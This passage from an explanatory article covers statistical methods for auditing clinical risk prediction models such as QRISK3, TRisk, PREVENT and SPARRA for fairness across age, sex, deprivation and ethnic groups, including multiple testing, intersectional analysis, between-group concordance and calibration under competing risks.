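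Roy and colleagues used a less strict alternative, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps rather than the chance of any false alarm. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a cut-off of 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests. For example, five comparisons might give p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.021, 0.060 and 0.300. The cut-offs are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three gaps count as findings, whereas only the first would under Bonferroni.

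Neither correction works if the auditor tries several versions of the analysis and reports only one. In the Stanford data, if patients in their sixties and seventies are merged into one group, the model found 2 of 25 cases, with an exact interval of 1% to 26%. This makes the evidence of poor sensitivity between 60 and 80 look stronger than it is, because the two decades were merged for their low results. An auditor who can move the age boundaries after seeing the results can nearly always find a gap or make one disappear.

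Before looking at any results, the auditor should therefore write down the groups, age boundaries, metrics, threshold and smallest gap that would matter (pre-specification). The auditor can still follow up a surprising result, but a gap found that way needs checking in new data.

Corrections for multiple testing also make real problems easier to miss, especially in the smallest groups. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated that if a model turns down 90% of the population, it can turn down every member of a group of fewer than 35 people without the difference reaching significance. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) reports a simulation with a built-in gap of 0.15. The test found the gap in about 95% of runs when the subgroup size was 120, but in only 9% when it was 5. The paper recommends publishing the raw gap, its interval,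 the counts and the smallest detectable gap for every group, and treating the result as unresolved when a group is too small. An audit that reports "no significant difference" for such a group makes a lack of data look like evidence that the model is unbiased.

### Borrowing strength from other groups

An alternative to merging small groups is to estimate them together with a hierarchical model. This keeps each group separate but pulls its estimate towards the average, and it pulls hardest where there is least data. In the simplest version:

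pooled estimate = w × the group's own rate + (1 − w) × the overall rate

w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across groups, which the model estimates from the data. Suppose τ is 5 points and the overall sensitivity is 70%. A group with 50 outcomes has a sensitivity of 54%, with a standard error of about 7 points. Its weight w is 0.33, so the pooled estimate is about 65%. With 1,000 outcomes and the same sensitivity, w would be 0.91 and the estimate 55%.

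Pooled estimates are closer to the truth on average, because extreme results in small groups are often due to chance. But if the model really finds only 54% of cases in the small group, pooling hides most of the problem because the group is small. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) similarly objects that Bayesian estimates of this kind may be more accurate but do not support the same statistical and ethical assessment as a confidence interval. An auditor who pools should publish the unpooled rate beside the pooled one.

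Ferrara and colleagues use the usual large-sample interval if there are at least 30 people in each of the four categories they compare (selected and not selected, inside and outside the group). Otherwise they use a Bayesian interval, which remains usable with small counts but is often very wide.

### Combinations of characteristics

A model can work badly for older women in deprived areas even when separate analyses of age, sex and deprivation all look acceptable. Intersectional analysis examines such combinations of characteristics. A national dataset can be large enough to analyse some of them. The SPARRA cohort, for example, contains roughly 85,000 women aged 65 and over in the most deprived fifth of areas. But five age bands, two sexes, five levels of deprivation and five ethnic groups make 250 combinations, and many would have hardly any outcomes even in a national dataset. The conclusions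 can also depend on how finely the auditor divides the patients, as Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Demographic Balance* for models of death in intensive care.

Souligne and Subbian (2026), in *FairLogue*, present a toolkit for intersectional audits and test it on data from All of Us, an American research programme that recruits people whom medical studies often leave out. Their model predicted whether patients would need surgery within six months of a glaucoma diagnosis. The cohort had 3,880 patients, of whom 726 had surgery. The model's sensitivity in the held-out patients was:

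| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Black** | 66% | 72% | 69% |
| **White** | 78% | 45% | 61% |
| **All** | 72% | 56% | |

Sensitivity differed by 8 points by race and 17 by gender, but by 33 between white women, who had the highest sensitivity, and white men, who had the lowest. Few auditors would have singled out white men in advance. Among Black patients, sensitivity was slightly higher for men than for women, and comparing all men with all women averages these two patterns.

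However, gaps between smaller groups are larger partly because of arithmetic. The rate for all women is an average of the rates for smaller groups of women, so it must lie between the highest and lowest of them. If both analyses include the same patients, the widest intersectional gap can never be smaller than the gap by race or gender alone. Chance widens it further. If a model had a true sensitivity of 70% in everyone, the measured sensitivity in two groups with 100 outcomes each would differ by about 5 points on average. If the same patients were split into four groups of 50, the highest and lowest would differ by about 13 points on average.

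Fairlogue therefore compares the results with what would happen if group membership did not matter. It keeps the fitted model, randomly reassigns patients to race and gender groups, and recalculates the differences in error rates. A "u-value" summarises how far the real differences exceed the random ones, beyond a set tolerance. In the glaucoma study, the researchers used 200 random reassignments and a tolerance of 0.1, and the u-values were close to zero.

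In *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue*, Souligne and Subbian (2026) repeated the exercise for two published models. One predicted bleeding within 90 days among 12,850 people taking SSRI antidepressants, and the other predicted stroke within two years among 11,160 people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. For stroke, the gap in sensitivity was 1.8 points by race, 3.2 by gender and 9.4 for the two combined, and the u-values were again near zero. For bleeding, the results showed no sign of unequal false positives, but the average u-values for false negatives ranged from 0.14 to 0.315. The groups' confidence intervals overlapped heavily, and the researchers concluded that most of the gaps were similar to those expected if group membership were random.

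This is weak evidence that the models are fair. Only 667 people in the bleeding study had a bleed. At the overall rate, that would include about ten of its 183 Asian participants, and dividing them by gender would leave even fewer in each group. Souligne and Subbian also caution that u-values move towards zero whenever race and gender are only weakly related to the outcome, regardless of how the model behaves.

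A u-value near zero also doesn't mean that chance explains the raw gap. If surgery was as common in the glaucoma test group as in the whole cohort, about 45 white women and 45 white men had it, and the 95% interval for the gap between them runs from roughly 14 to 52 points, which chance alone would rarely produce. The u-value can still be near zero because Fairlogue estimates each group's error rates after taking account of other information in the record, such as illnesses and measurements, so a gap that arises through those factors can disappear from its results.

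### Holding age, sex and deprivation fixed

The same difficulty arises with any adjusted comparison, in which the auditor recalculates the gap between two groups as if they were alike in other respects. The usual method is standardisation. The auditor measures the error rate separately at each level of the other characteristic and then averages those rates using the same mix for both groups. In this invented example, the other characteristic is deprivation:

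| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate in deprived areas | 50% | 50% |
| False negative rate elsewhere | 20% | 20% |
| Share of outcomes in deprived areas | 60% | 20% |
| **Overall false negative rate** | **38%** | **26%** |

The unadjusted gap is 12 points. If 40% of outcomes in both groups came from deprived areas, both would have a rate of 32% (0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 20%), and the gap would be zero. To adjust for age, sex and deprivation together, the auditor weights the rates for every combination of the three in the same way, or uses a regression to estimate the rates.

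The adjusted result helps to locate the cause. Here the model does badly in deprived areas, whichever group a patient belongs to, so a remedy should start there. But the model still misses 38% of the people in group A who have the outcome. If group A is an ethnic minority whose members more often live in deprived areas because of discrimination in work or housing, deprivation is one way that discrimination harms them, and adjusting for it hides the problem the audit is meant to find. Adjusting for age is usually easier to defend, since a group that is younger on average will have more patients below a fixed threshold because of age alone. In either case, an auditor should publish the unadjusted gap, because that is the one patients experience.

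Adjustment can also hide gaps between groups by averaging them. If the model misses more women than men under 60 and more men than women over 60, the age-adjusted gap between the sexes may be zero. Looking at each age band separately would reveal both gaps.

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) separates two situations. In the first, the groups have a different mix of patients, but people with the same record have the same risk in either group, so adjusting for the contents of the record accounts for the difference between the groups. In the second, the same record means a higher risk in one group than in the other, perhaps because a known illness is more dangerous in that group or because more illness goes unrecorded. Adjusting for the record then does not remove the difference in risk, so the auditor needs to examine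 calibration within each group.

Adjusting for other characteristics can widen a gap between groups as well as narrow it. When Thoma and colleagues held age, sex and deprivation fixed, the urban-rural difference in SPARRA's missed admissions shrank, but the difference between the mainland and the islands grew. Adjustment can also bring back the problem of small numbers. Only 2.1% of the 80,000 islanders in the cohort lived in the most deprived fifth of areas, compared with 21.5% of the whole cohort. If an auditor reweights the islanders to match the whole cohort's mix of deprivation, about 1,700 people receive more than a fifth of the weight in the islands' adjusted rate, and far fewer of them would have had an emergency admission.

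## How well the model ranks patients within and between groups

A wide age range makes patients easier to rank and so raises a model's C-statistic. Measuring the C-statistic separately in each age band removes most of this effect, but it also leaves out every comparison between patients in different bands.

### How a wide age range raises the C-statistic

The formal definition is:

C = P(Rᵢ > Rⱼ | Tᵢ < Tⱼ)

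R is a patient's predicted risk, T is the time until the outcome, and patient i has the outcome first. Real records don't contain T for every patient, so researchers count only comparable pairs, in which the patient with the shorter follow-up had the outcome. If one woman has a stroke in year three and another is still well in year five, the pair counts. It would not count if the second woman had left the practice in year two, because she could have had a stroke before the first woman did.

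Suppose 10 of 1,000 younger people and 100 of 1,000 older people have a heart attack within ten years. The model has a C-statistic of 0.60 inside each age band, and it gives every older person a higher risk than every younger person. There are four kinds of pair:

| Had a heart attack | Did not | Pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | Younger | 9,900 | 5,940 (60%) |
| Older | Older | 90,000 | 54,000 (60%) |
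| Older | Younger | 99,000 | 99,000 (100%) |
| Younger | Older | 9,000 | 0 (0%) |
| **All pairs** | | **207,900** | **158,940 (76%)** |

The overall C-statistic is 0.76, well above the 0.60 in either band. Almost half the pairs match an older person who had a heart attack with a younger person who did not, and the model ranks all of these correctly from age alone. It ranks every pair in the fourth row incorrectly, but those are only 4% of the total. For simplicity, the table leaves out pairs in which both people had a heart attack.

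A model that used only the age band and ranked patients within each band at random would have a C-statistic of 0.72, so everything else in the record adds only 0.05. An auditor can check a real model the same way by calculating the C-statistic for age alone in the same patients and publishing it beside the model's. A stricter check uses only pairs of patients born within a year or two of each other.

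### QRISK3 loses much of its ranking ability with age

QRISK3 shows the same pattern in real patients. Livingstone and colleagues tested it on the third of their CPRD cohort that they had held back, 494,865 women and 473,392 men. These are the C-statistics, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Age | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to 84 | 0.863 (0.858 to 0.868) | 0.832 (0.827 to 0.836) |
| 25 to 44 | 0.765 (0.747 to 0.783) | 0.740 (0.727 to 0.753) |
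| 45 to 64 | 0.708 (0.698 to 0.717) | 0.679 (0.672 to 0.686) |
| 65 to 74 | 0.641 (0.631 to 0.652) | 0.606 (0.596 to 0.615) |
| 75 to 84 | 0.613 (0.604 to 0.622) | 0.590 (0.580 to 0.601) |

QRISK3 ranks patients much less accurately within every age band than it does overall. Among men aged 75 to 84, it ranks 59 of every 100 comparable pairs correctly, compared with 50 for random guessing.

Some of the drop in the C-statistic at 65 comes from the narrower age range, since the two younger bands span 20 years each and the two older ones span ten. But the C-statistic also falls between bands of equal width. In women, it falls from 0.765 to 0.708 between the two younger bands and from 0.641 to 0.613 between the two older ones. QRISK3 ranks women better than men in every band, by 0.02 to 0.04, so the difference between the sexes is not just a result of the women's ages being more spread out.

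*Independent external validation of the QRISK3 cardiovascular disease risk prediction model* (Parsons, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also tested the score in 403,370 UK Biobank volunteers, who were nearly all aged 40 to 69 and healthier than the general population. The overall C-statistic was 0.722 in women and 0.697 in men, about 0.14 lower than in CPRD. Most of this gap probably comes from the narrower age range in UK Biobank, because among people aged 65 and over the C-statistic was just under 0.62 in women and 0.60 in men, close to the CPRD figures for ages 65 to 74. The standard deviation of age was 8 years among the women in UK Biobank and 15 among those in CPRD.

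UK Biobank data also confirm that the decline with age is real. Because of the recruitment limits, the youngest band consisted mostly of people aged 40 to 44 and the oldest mostly of people aged 65 to 69, so the two were about equally wide. The C-statistic still fell from 0.72 to just under 0.62 in women and from 0.73 to 0.60 in men. Parsons and colleagues also report the D-index, which can be read as the logarithm of the ratio of event rates in a high-risk and a low-risk group. Taking the exponential gives a ratio of about four among the youngest women but only about two among the oldest.

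Competing deaths don't seem to explain the poor ranking in old age. CRISK, the alternative to QRISK3 that Livingstone and colleagues built to allow for them, had a C-statistic of 0.614 in women aged 75 to 84, against 0.613 for QRISK3. In men of that age it was 0.594 against 0.590. Adding a score for other illnesses to CRISK raised the C-statistic to 0.616 in the women but lowered it to 0.570 in the men. Allowing for competing deaths does more to reduce the overprediction of risk in older people, which is a calibration problem.

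QRISK3 also ranked patients less accurately among those with several illnesses. In women, its C-statistic was 0.861 for those with none of the conditions in the Charlson index, a standard comorbidity score, and 0.754 for those scoring three or more. In men, the figures were 0.824 and 0.695. Age probably explains part of the difference, because people with many illnesses are mostly older. Dividing patients by both age and comorbidity would show how much age contributes.

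### TRisk does better, but its subgroup tests are limited

If QRISK3 ranks older people badly because it uses too little information about them, a model that uses more of the record should do better. Rao and colleagues tested this in their study of TRisk, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in June 2025. The study included 747,076 patients aged 25 to 84, of whom about 4.5% had a cardiovascular event during follow-up. The comparison included DeepSurv, a neural network that used the same predictors as QRISK3.

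| Model | Input | C-statistic (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| QRISK3 | About 20 predictors | 0.831 (0.826 to 0.835) |
| DeepSurv | The same predictors | 0.846 (0.841 to 0.850) |
| TRisk | The full coded history | 0.910 (0.906 to 0.913) |

Replacing the regression with a neural network, DeepSurv, gained 0.015, and moving from DeepSurv to TRisk gained another 0.064. The extra data TRisk uses is the most likely explanation for the second gain, but the comparison doesn't prove this because the two models also differ in design.

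TRisk's lead grew when Rao and colleagues narrowed the age range, as one would expect if its advantage comes from information other than age. In the worked example, a second model that also separates old from young perfectly, but has a C-statistic of 0.75 within each band, would score 0.84 overall. Its lead over the first model is 0.15 within a band but only 0.07 across all ages, because both models correctly rank every pair of one old and one young patient. Rao and colleagues suggest that age normally stands in for risk factors that the record measures poorly or not at all, and that TRisk relies less on age for this purpose.

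The narrower age ranges used to test TRisk were 40 to 69 and 40 to 84. Both are still wide, and the second includes pairs of patients up to 44 years apart. Neither result shows how well TRisk ranks 75- to 84-year-olds among themselves, the age group in which QRISK3 is weakest.

Three-quarters of the patients were also followed for less than six years, so the comparable pairs come mostly from events soon after the start date. A model that uses the whole record may predict these early events particularly well. For example, it might use a recent investigation for chest pain, which QRISK3 does not. The 0.910 is therefore better evidence about the next few years than about the full ten.

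Rao and colleagues write that they found "no such evidence" of bias "at least in major patient subgroups". In support, they report that TRisk ranked patients better than the other models in both sexes and at every level of deprivation, and that its C-statistic varied less between these groups. This is useful evidence that TRisk's better ranking is not confined to men or to affluent areas, especially as the model was not given sex or deprivation.

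The C-statistic does not show whether the predicted risks are right for each group. If a developer subtracted five percentage points from every woman's predicted risk, neither sex's C-statistic would change, but a woman would need a true risk of 15% to reach the 10% threshold for a statin. TRisk has to infer sex from other entries, so it could make this kind of error, and only calibration by sex would reveal it. Rao and colleagues describe calibration only for the whole cohort.

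Rao and colleagues did not include ethnicity in their subgroup analyses either. Ethnicity was unknown for 67% of the patients in the test set, and some of the recorded groups were small. At the cohort's overall event rate, about 20 of the 449 Bangladeshi patients and 60 of the 1,358 Pakistani patients would have an event, too few for a precise C-statistic. The study also excluded anyone with no records at the start date, since TRisk would have had no input data for them. That is reasonable for developing a model, but the results don't show how well it ranks people who had never consulted.

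Rao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *A transformer-based survival model for prediction of all-cause mortality*, adapted TRisk to predict death in patients with heart failure. A University of Oxford summary of the work used the same reasoning, taking consistent performance across age groups and sexes as "indicating reduced bias in the modelling". The accompanying figure compares C-statistics, so the conclusion should be limited to how well the model ranks patients within those groups.

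### Comparing patients from different groups

A practice that can review only some of its patients has to choose between men and women, and between old and young. Separate C-statistics do not describe those choices. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, propose a measure that does, the group-conditional concordance index (xCI):

xCI(a, b) = P(Rᵢ > Rⱼ | Tᵢ < Tⱼ, i in group a, j in group b)

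xCI(a, b) is the C-statistic restricted to pairs in which a person from group a had the outcome before a person from group b. If a and b are the same group, it is that group's ordinary C-statistic. If they differ, the order matters, because xCI(women, men) covers pairs in which the woman had the outcome first and xCI(men, women) covers pairs in which the man did.

The four rows of the worked example show the xCI values for two groups, which are 0.60, 0.60, 1 and 0. Wang and colleagues prove that the overall C-statistic is an average of such values, weighted by the number of comparable pairs of each kind. A model can therefore misrank every pair in which a younger person had the heart attack and still have a good overall C-statistic.

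They also show why separate C-statistics miss this kind of failure. Adding the same amount to the score of everyone in group a doesn't change how the model ranks them against each other, but it can change how they rank against people in group b. Raising group a's scores this way therefore improves xCI(a, b) and worsens xCI(b, a), but changes neither group's own C-statistic.

Wang and colleagues fitted models to predict death among 7,874 real patients aged 50 and over in Minnesota. With sex as a predictor, the standard regression correctly ranked 80% of pairs of a man and a woman if the man died first, but only 43% if the woman did. Without sex, these figures became 64% and 63%, while the C-statistic within each sex changed by less than 0.003. The researchers then shifted two blood measurements in the data for all the women, so that these measurements revealed a patient's sex. The model without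 sex now ranked 77% of pairs correctly if the man died first and 46% if the woman did. Leaving a characteristic out of a model may therefore achieve little if other entries in the record carry the same information.

Groups can also differ in how long their members stay under observation. The researchers correct for this by giving more weight to pairs they were less likely to observe. If 40% of group a and 60% of group b are still under observation at five years, the chance of observing a pair at that point is 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%, so each observed pair counts about 4.2 times. The correction assumes that, within a group, leaving observation is unrelated to a person's predicted risk. This assumption can fail in British cardiovascular data. Livingstone and colleagues, for example, ended follow-up when a patient started a statin, and doctors offer statins to the patients with the highest scores.

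### Men and women in the PREVENT equations

Wang and colleagues also tested PREVENT, the American Heart Association's equations for cardiovascular risk. PREVENT has separate equations for men and women and does not use race. They used records of about 20,000 patients from Truveta, a company that pools records from American health systems. In the table, "atherosclerotic disease" means disease caused by narrowed arteries, such as heart attacks and most strokes.

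| Outcome | Two men | Two women | Man first, then woman | Woman first, then man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atherosclerotic disease | 0.698 | 0.801 | 0.792 | 0.700 |
| Heart failure | 0.823 | 0.861 | 0.862 | 0.823 |
| Either | 0.745 | 0.825 | 0.815 | 0.755 |

PREVENT ranks patients more accurately among women than among men, according to the C-statistics calculated separately for each sex. Comparisons between the sexes seem to favour men, because the model ranks a man and a woman correctly more often when the man develops the disease first. Wang and colleagues conclude that if PREVENT were used to decide who received preventive care, women would be wrongly placed behind men more often than the reverse. They add that this gap is smaller than the one between the separate C-statistics and is not a substantial disparity.

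The table supports a more favourable reading for women, because PREVENT ranked women who became ill about as highly as men who became ill. For atherosclerotic disease, women who became ill scored higher than men who stayed well for longer in 70.0% of pairs, and men who became ill did so in 69.8%. When the comparison was with women who stayed well for longer, the figures were 80.1% for women who became ill and 79.2% for men who became ill. The gap comes from the people who stayed well, because the men among them had higher scores than the women and were harder to outrank. If anything, that means more unnecessary treatment for men rather than more missed disease in women. The same is true of heart failure and of the two outcomes combined, although the researchers give no confidence intervals for any of these figures.

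Their models of ten-year stroke risk, which used data from three American cohort studies, show a different pattern. The standard regression had a C-statistic of 0.72 in Black participants and 0.75 in white participants. In pairs of one Black and one white person, it ranked 83% correctly when the Black person had the stroke first, but only 62% when the white person did. Here the scores of people who had strokes differed between the groups too. When compared with a white person who stayed well for longer, the person who had a stroke ranked higher in 83% of pairs if they were Black and 75% if they were white.

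### An accurate model can also rank groups unequally

A gap between the two directions is not in itself evidence of bias. In the first section's example, the model predicts every risk correctly, and the risks are 30% and 12% in the older group and 15% and 2% in the younger. An older person who has the event outranks a younger person who does not in 97% of pairs, but a younger person who has the event outranks an older person who does not in only 25%. Closing that gap would mean giving someone an incorrect risk.

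The stroke result may have the same explanation, if Black participants really were at higher risk. An auditor who finds a large gap should therefore check calibration in both groups. The gap reflects a real difference in risk if the predicted risks are right in both, but if they are too low in one group, the model is ranking that group's members too low.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that how much a gap matters also depends on what the score is used for. A GP who has time to review only the top 30 patients on a SPARRA list is choosing between patients from different groups, and a younger patient ranked too low loses a review to someone else. Under the English statin rule, patients don't compete because everyone at or above 10% is offered a statin, so errors at the threshold matter more than the order of the list.

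Age complicates comparisons between the sexes too. A 75-year-old man and a 40-year-old woman are easy to rank because they are so far apart in age. A wide age range can therefore raise all four values in a table like the one for PREVENT and make the differences between them harder to see. Repeating the analysis within ten-year age bands would largely avoid this.

### A single figure for each group

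The number of xCI values is the square of the number of groups. Two sexes need four values, but splitting each sex into five age bands makes ten groups, which need 100. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, August 2026) proposes one value per group instead. This group-level concordance index (gCI) is the C-statistic over all comparable pairs in which at least one person belongs to the group. A companion measure, the gAUC, is the equivalent for yes-or-no outcomes and ignores when events happened.

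They applied both to PREVENT's predictions of atherosclerotic disease in 166,088 Truveta patients, of whom 2,934 had an event. The "within" columns count only pairs in which both patients belong to the group.

| Group | Within, by time | gCI | Within, yes or no | gAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public insurance | 0.683 | 0.630 | 0.676 | 0.825 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.779 | 0.841 | 0.781 | 0.710 |
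| Not Hispanic or Latino | 0.789 | 0.775 | 0.777 | 0.785 |
| Asian | 0.769 | 0.840 | 0.785 | 0.710 |
| Black | 0.777 | 0.765 | 0.772 | 0.790 |
| White | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.773 | 0.789 |

The researchers emphasise the result for insurance. Patients with private insurance had a gCI of 0.816. The gap between public and private insurance was 0.186 in gCI, compared with 0.104 in the C-statistics within each group. They conclude that comparisons between groups exposed a larger disparity.

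But the two new measures give contradictory results. PREVENT ranks patients with public insurance badly and Asian patients very well by gCI, but does the opposite by gAUC. The two patterns should be almost the same, because both measures describe the same model in the same patients and 98% of those patients had no event, yet the article calls them "related but not identical". The figures within each group do agree, to within 0.02. The reversal could arise if one calculation mostly counted pairs in which the group's member had the event and the other mostly counted pairs in which the member did not. Until someone explains the reversal, neither column is good evidence about which patients PREVENT works badly for.

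Even when calculated correctly, the group-level measure can hide ranking failures. In the worked example, the model correctly ranks 104,940 of the 117,900 pairs that include a younger person, which gives the younger group a figure of 0.89, compared with 0.77 for the older group. The measure therefore makes the model look better for younger people, although it never ranks a younger person who has a heart attack above an older person who does not. The 99,000 easy pairs in which the younger person stayed well far outnumber those failures. For a few groups, the full table of xCI values is safer. For many groups, an auditor can choose the comparisons that matter in advance and report each direction separately, with the number of pairs behind it.

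## Whether predicted risks match what happens in each group

If a model predicts a 12% risk for an 80-year-old man whose true risk is 9%, he is offered a statin even though his true risk is below the 10% threshold for offering one. To find errors like this, an auditor has to check calibration in each group separately.

### Reading calibration in one group

The simplest measure is the observed-to-expected ratio:

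O/E = observed risk / average predicted risk

If a model gives women over 75 an average risk of 25% and 20% of them have an event, the ratio of observed to expected events (O/E) is 0.8. The model overpredicts if the ratio is below 1 and underpredicts if it is above 1. The approximate 95% interval is O/E × exp(±1.96/√events), where "events" is the number observed. For a ratio of 0.8, the interval is 0.61 to 1.06 with 50 events, which includes 1, and 0.75 to 0.85 with 1,000 events.

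The ratio also depends on the length of follow-up. In *Benefits and harms of antihypertensive treatment*, Wang, Koshiaris and colleagues (2026) tested a new cardiovascular model, STRATIFY-CVD, on 3.8 million patients. The model is for people whose systolic blood pressure is at least 130 mmHg. The ratio was 1.000 at ten years but 0.907 at one year, so the model predicted about 10% too many events in the first year.

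A ratio of 1 can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 5% for half a group and 25% for the other half, an average of 15%. In fact, 10% of the first half and 20% of the second half have an event, which also averages 15%. The ratio is 1, but everyone in the first half falls below the 10% threshold and misses an offer.

The calibration slope detects this. It is b in the equation:

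logit(observed risk) = a + b × logit(predicted risk)

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). Perfect calibration gives a slope of 1 and an intercept (a) of 0. Predictions are too spread out if the slope is below 1 and too close together if it is above 1. In the example, the slope is 0.44 and the intercept is −0.90.

A calibration curve shows at which levels of predicted risk the model is inaccurate. The auditor sorts the group by predicted risk, usually into ten equal parts, and plots each part's observed risk against its average predicted risk. The model overpredicts risk where points fall below the diagonal and underpredicts it where they fall above. In an audit of statin offers, the part of the curve around the 10% treatment threshold matters most, because correcting a prediction from 40% to 30% would not change whether a patient is offered a statin.

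Some studies instead use the Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. It is a poor way to compare groups because it falls when the outcome is rarer. In *Benchmarking survival machine learning models for 10-year cardiovascular disease risk prediction*, Liu, Krentz and colleagues (2026) took QRISK3's lower score in women (0.069, against 0.104 in men) as a sign of better calibration. But about 6% of the women's records in their data were followed by an event, compared with 10% of the men's, and that difference alone would lower the women's score.

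### Why standard models overpredict in old age

Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle built QRISK3 with Cox regression, the standard method for survival data (*Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, 2017). As ordinarily used, Cox regression does not account for competing risks, because it treats a patient who dies of cancer like one who moves to another practice.

Suppose an older group has a yearly rate of 3% for cardiovascular events and 5% for deaths from other causes. A model that ignores the other deaths calculates the ten-year risk as:

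1 − e^(−0.03 × 10) = 25.9%

The true figure is lower because it allows for them:

0.03 / (0.03 + 0.05) × (1 − e^(−0.08 × 10)) = 20.7%

The second part of this formula is the share of people who have a cardiovascular event or die within ten years, which is 55%. Three-eighths of them have the event first. In a group of 1,000, 207 people have an event, 344 die of something else first and 449 have neither outcome. The model's predictions are a quarter too high, so its O/E ratio is 0.80.

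In a young group with yearly rates of 0.2% and 0.1%, both formulas give about 2%. The error therefore grows with age and also affects younger people who are likely to die of another illness.

### Choosing the right observed risk

An audit can make the same mistake as the model. Most patients leave a study before ten years are up, so the auditor has to estimate the observed risk, and the usual method (the Kaplan-Meier estimator) also ignores competing deaths. The Aalen-Johansen estimator takes them into account:

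risk = sum over time of (share still alive and event-free) × (events / people at risk)

Suppose 10 of 100 people have a heart attack in the first year, and 20 others then die of something else. In the second year, 7 of the remaining 70 have a heart attack. The two-year risk is therefore 17%, which the Aalen-Johansen estimator calculates as 10% + 70% × 10%. Kaplan-Meier drops the 20 deaths from the calculation and gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%.

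With yearly rates of 3% and 5%, the Kaplan-Meier estimate of the observed ten-year risk would be 25.9%. This equals the faulty prediction, so the model would pass with an O/E ratio of 1.

*Effect of competing mortality risks on predictive performance* (Livingstone, Morales and colleagues, 2022) tested QFracture, a score that NICE recommends for deciding who needs bone-protecting drugs, on 5.4 million patients. The choice of estimator for observed risk reversed the result in older people. With Kaplan-Meier, which doesn't account for deaths from other causes, QFracture underpredicted fractures, especially in older people. With Aalen-Johansen, which does, it overpredicted considerably in the older age groups and in people with several illnesses. Among men in their nineties, deaths from other causes were almost ten times as common as major fractures.

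QFracture still underpredicted fractures in the population as a whole, because its developers had not counted those found only in hospital records, which Livingstone and colleagues did count. The score therefore had two errors in opposite directions, and which was larger depended on the patient's age.

Kaplan-Meier introduces little error in groups where few people die. *Development and validation of a postpartum cardiovascular disease risk prediction model* used it to calculate the ratio for QRISK3 in women who had been pregnant, and the example of the young group above suggests that the error would be negligible.

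Calculating a slope takes one more step, because the regression needs an outcome for every patient, including those who left early. An auditor can give each patient a "pseudo-value":

n × R − (n − 1) × R₋ᵢ

R is the Aalen-Johansen risk in all n patients, and R₋ᵢ is the same risk calculated without patient i. If nobody leaves early, the result is 1 for patients who had the event and 0 for everyone else.

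### CRISK and the effect of allowing for other deaths

CRISK is a Fine-Gray model, a type of regression that keeps people who die of other causes in the denominator. In the example with 100 people, the second-year rate becomes 7 out of 90 instead of 7 out of 70, and 1 − 0.9 × (83/90) gives the correct 17%. A second version, CRISK-CCI, adds the Charlson score for other illnesses, which helps predict who will die of other causes.

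Livingstone and colleagues compared both versions with QRISK3, using Aalen-Johansen for the observed risk:

| Group | QRISK3 | CRISK | CRISK-CCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | Some underprediction | Some underprediction | Some underprediction |
| Older women | Most overprediction | Modest overprediction | Excellent |
| Younger men | Some underprediction | Some underprediction | Excellent |
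| Older men, lower predicted risks | Overprediction | Good | Good |
| Older men, higher predicted risks | Overprediction | Overprediction | Overprediction |
| Higher predicted risks, at every level of comorbidity | Most overprediction | Less overprediction | Least overprediction |

The ordering supports the explanation that competing deaths cause much of QRISK3's overprediction. But the researchers judged calibration from plots and did not report a ratio or slope for each age band, so the size of the improvement is unclear. CRISK also had an advantage, because its developers tested it on patients from the database they had used to build it.

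Ahmed, Ambler and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about QRISK3 in *Stroke risk in older British men*. They found it relatively well calibrated for strokes in men who had no cardiovascular disease and were not taking statins. However, QRISK3 predicts the combined risk of stroke and coronary heart disease, so its calibration for strokes alone does not show that it predicts the combined risk correctly.

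Slightly fewer people would qualify for statins under CRISK-CCI at the 10% threshold. The number needed to treat is the number of people who must take a statin to prevent one event, assuming that statins prevent a quarter of events.

| | Women, QRISK3 | Women, CRISK-CCI | Men, QRISK3 | Men, CRISK-CCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People offered a statin | 79,825 (16.1%) | 73,029 (14.8%) | 112,632 (23.8%) | 107,371 (22.7%) |
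| Share of all events among them | 68.3% | 65.9% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
| Number needed to treat | 36.1 | 34.2 | 38.8 | 38.1 |

QRISK3 selects 6,796 more women overall than CRISK-CCI, which adds 307 events to the group it would treat. Statins would prevent about 77 of these events, or one for every 89 extra women treated, compared with one for every 60 extra men. The people CRISK-CCI leaves out therefore have less to gain than the average patient, though some would have avoided a heart attack. The counts include only events that occurred while each patient was in the study, often less than ten years, so the true ten-year numbers needed to treat would be lower.

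These net changes are small, but many people crossed the threshold in each direction. Among men with a QRISK3 score between 10% and 12.5%, 43.6% fell below the threshold when scored with CRISK-CCI. Among men with a QRISK3 score between 7.5% and 10%, 22.2% rose above it. The women who gained an offer were younger on average than those who lost one (58 years against 63) and twice as likely to smoke (40% against 20%).

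Although calibration improved, CRISK-CCI ranked men by risk slightly less accurately than QRISK3, with a C-statistic of 0.819 against 0.832. At a 20% threshold, its number needed to treat for men was also higher (27.1 against 26.5). An auditor who checked only calibration would miss both differences.

A risk model can account for deaths from other causes and still be poorly calibrated. QRISK-Lifetime, an older relative of QRISK3, accounts for them, but Livingstone, Morales and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of the QLifetime cardiovascular risk prediction tool*, found that it underpredicted ten-year risk in nearly every age group. The underprediction was largest at ages 75 to 84, where QRISK3 overpredicts.

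### QR4

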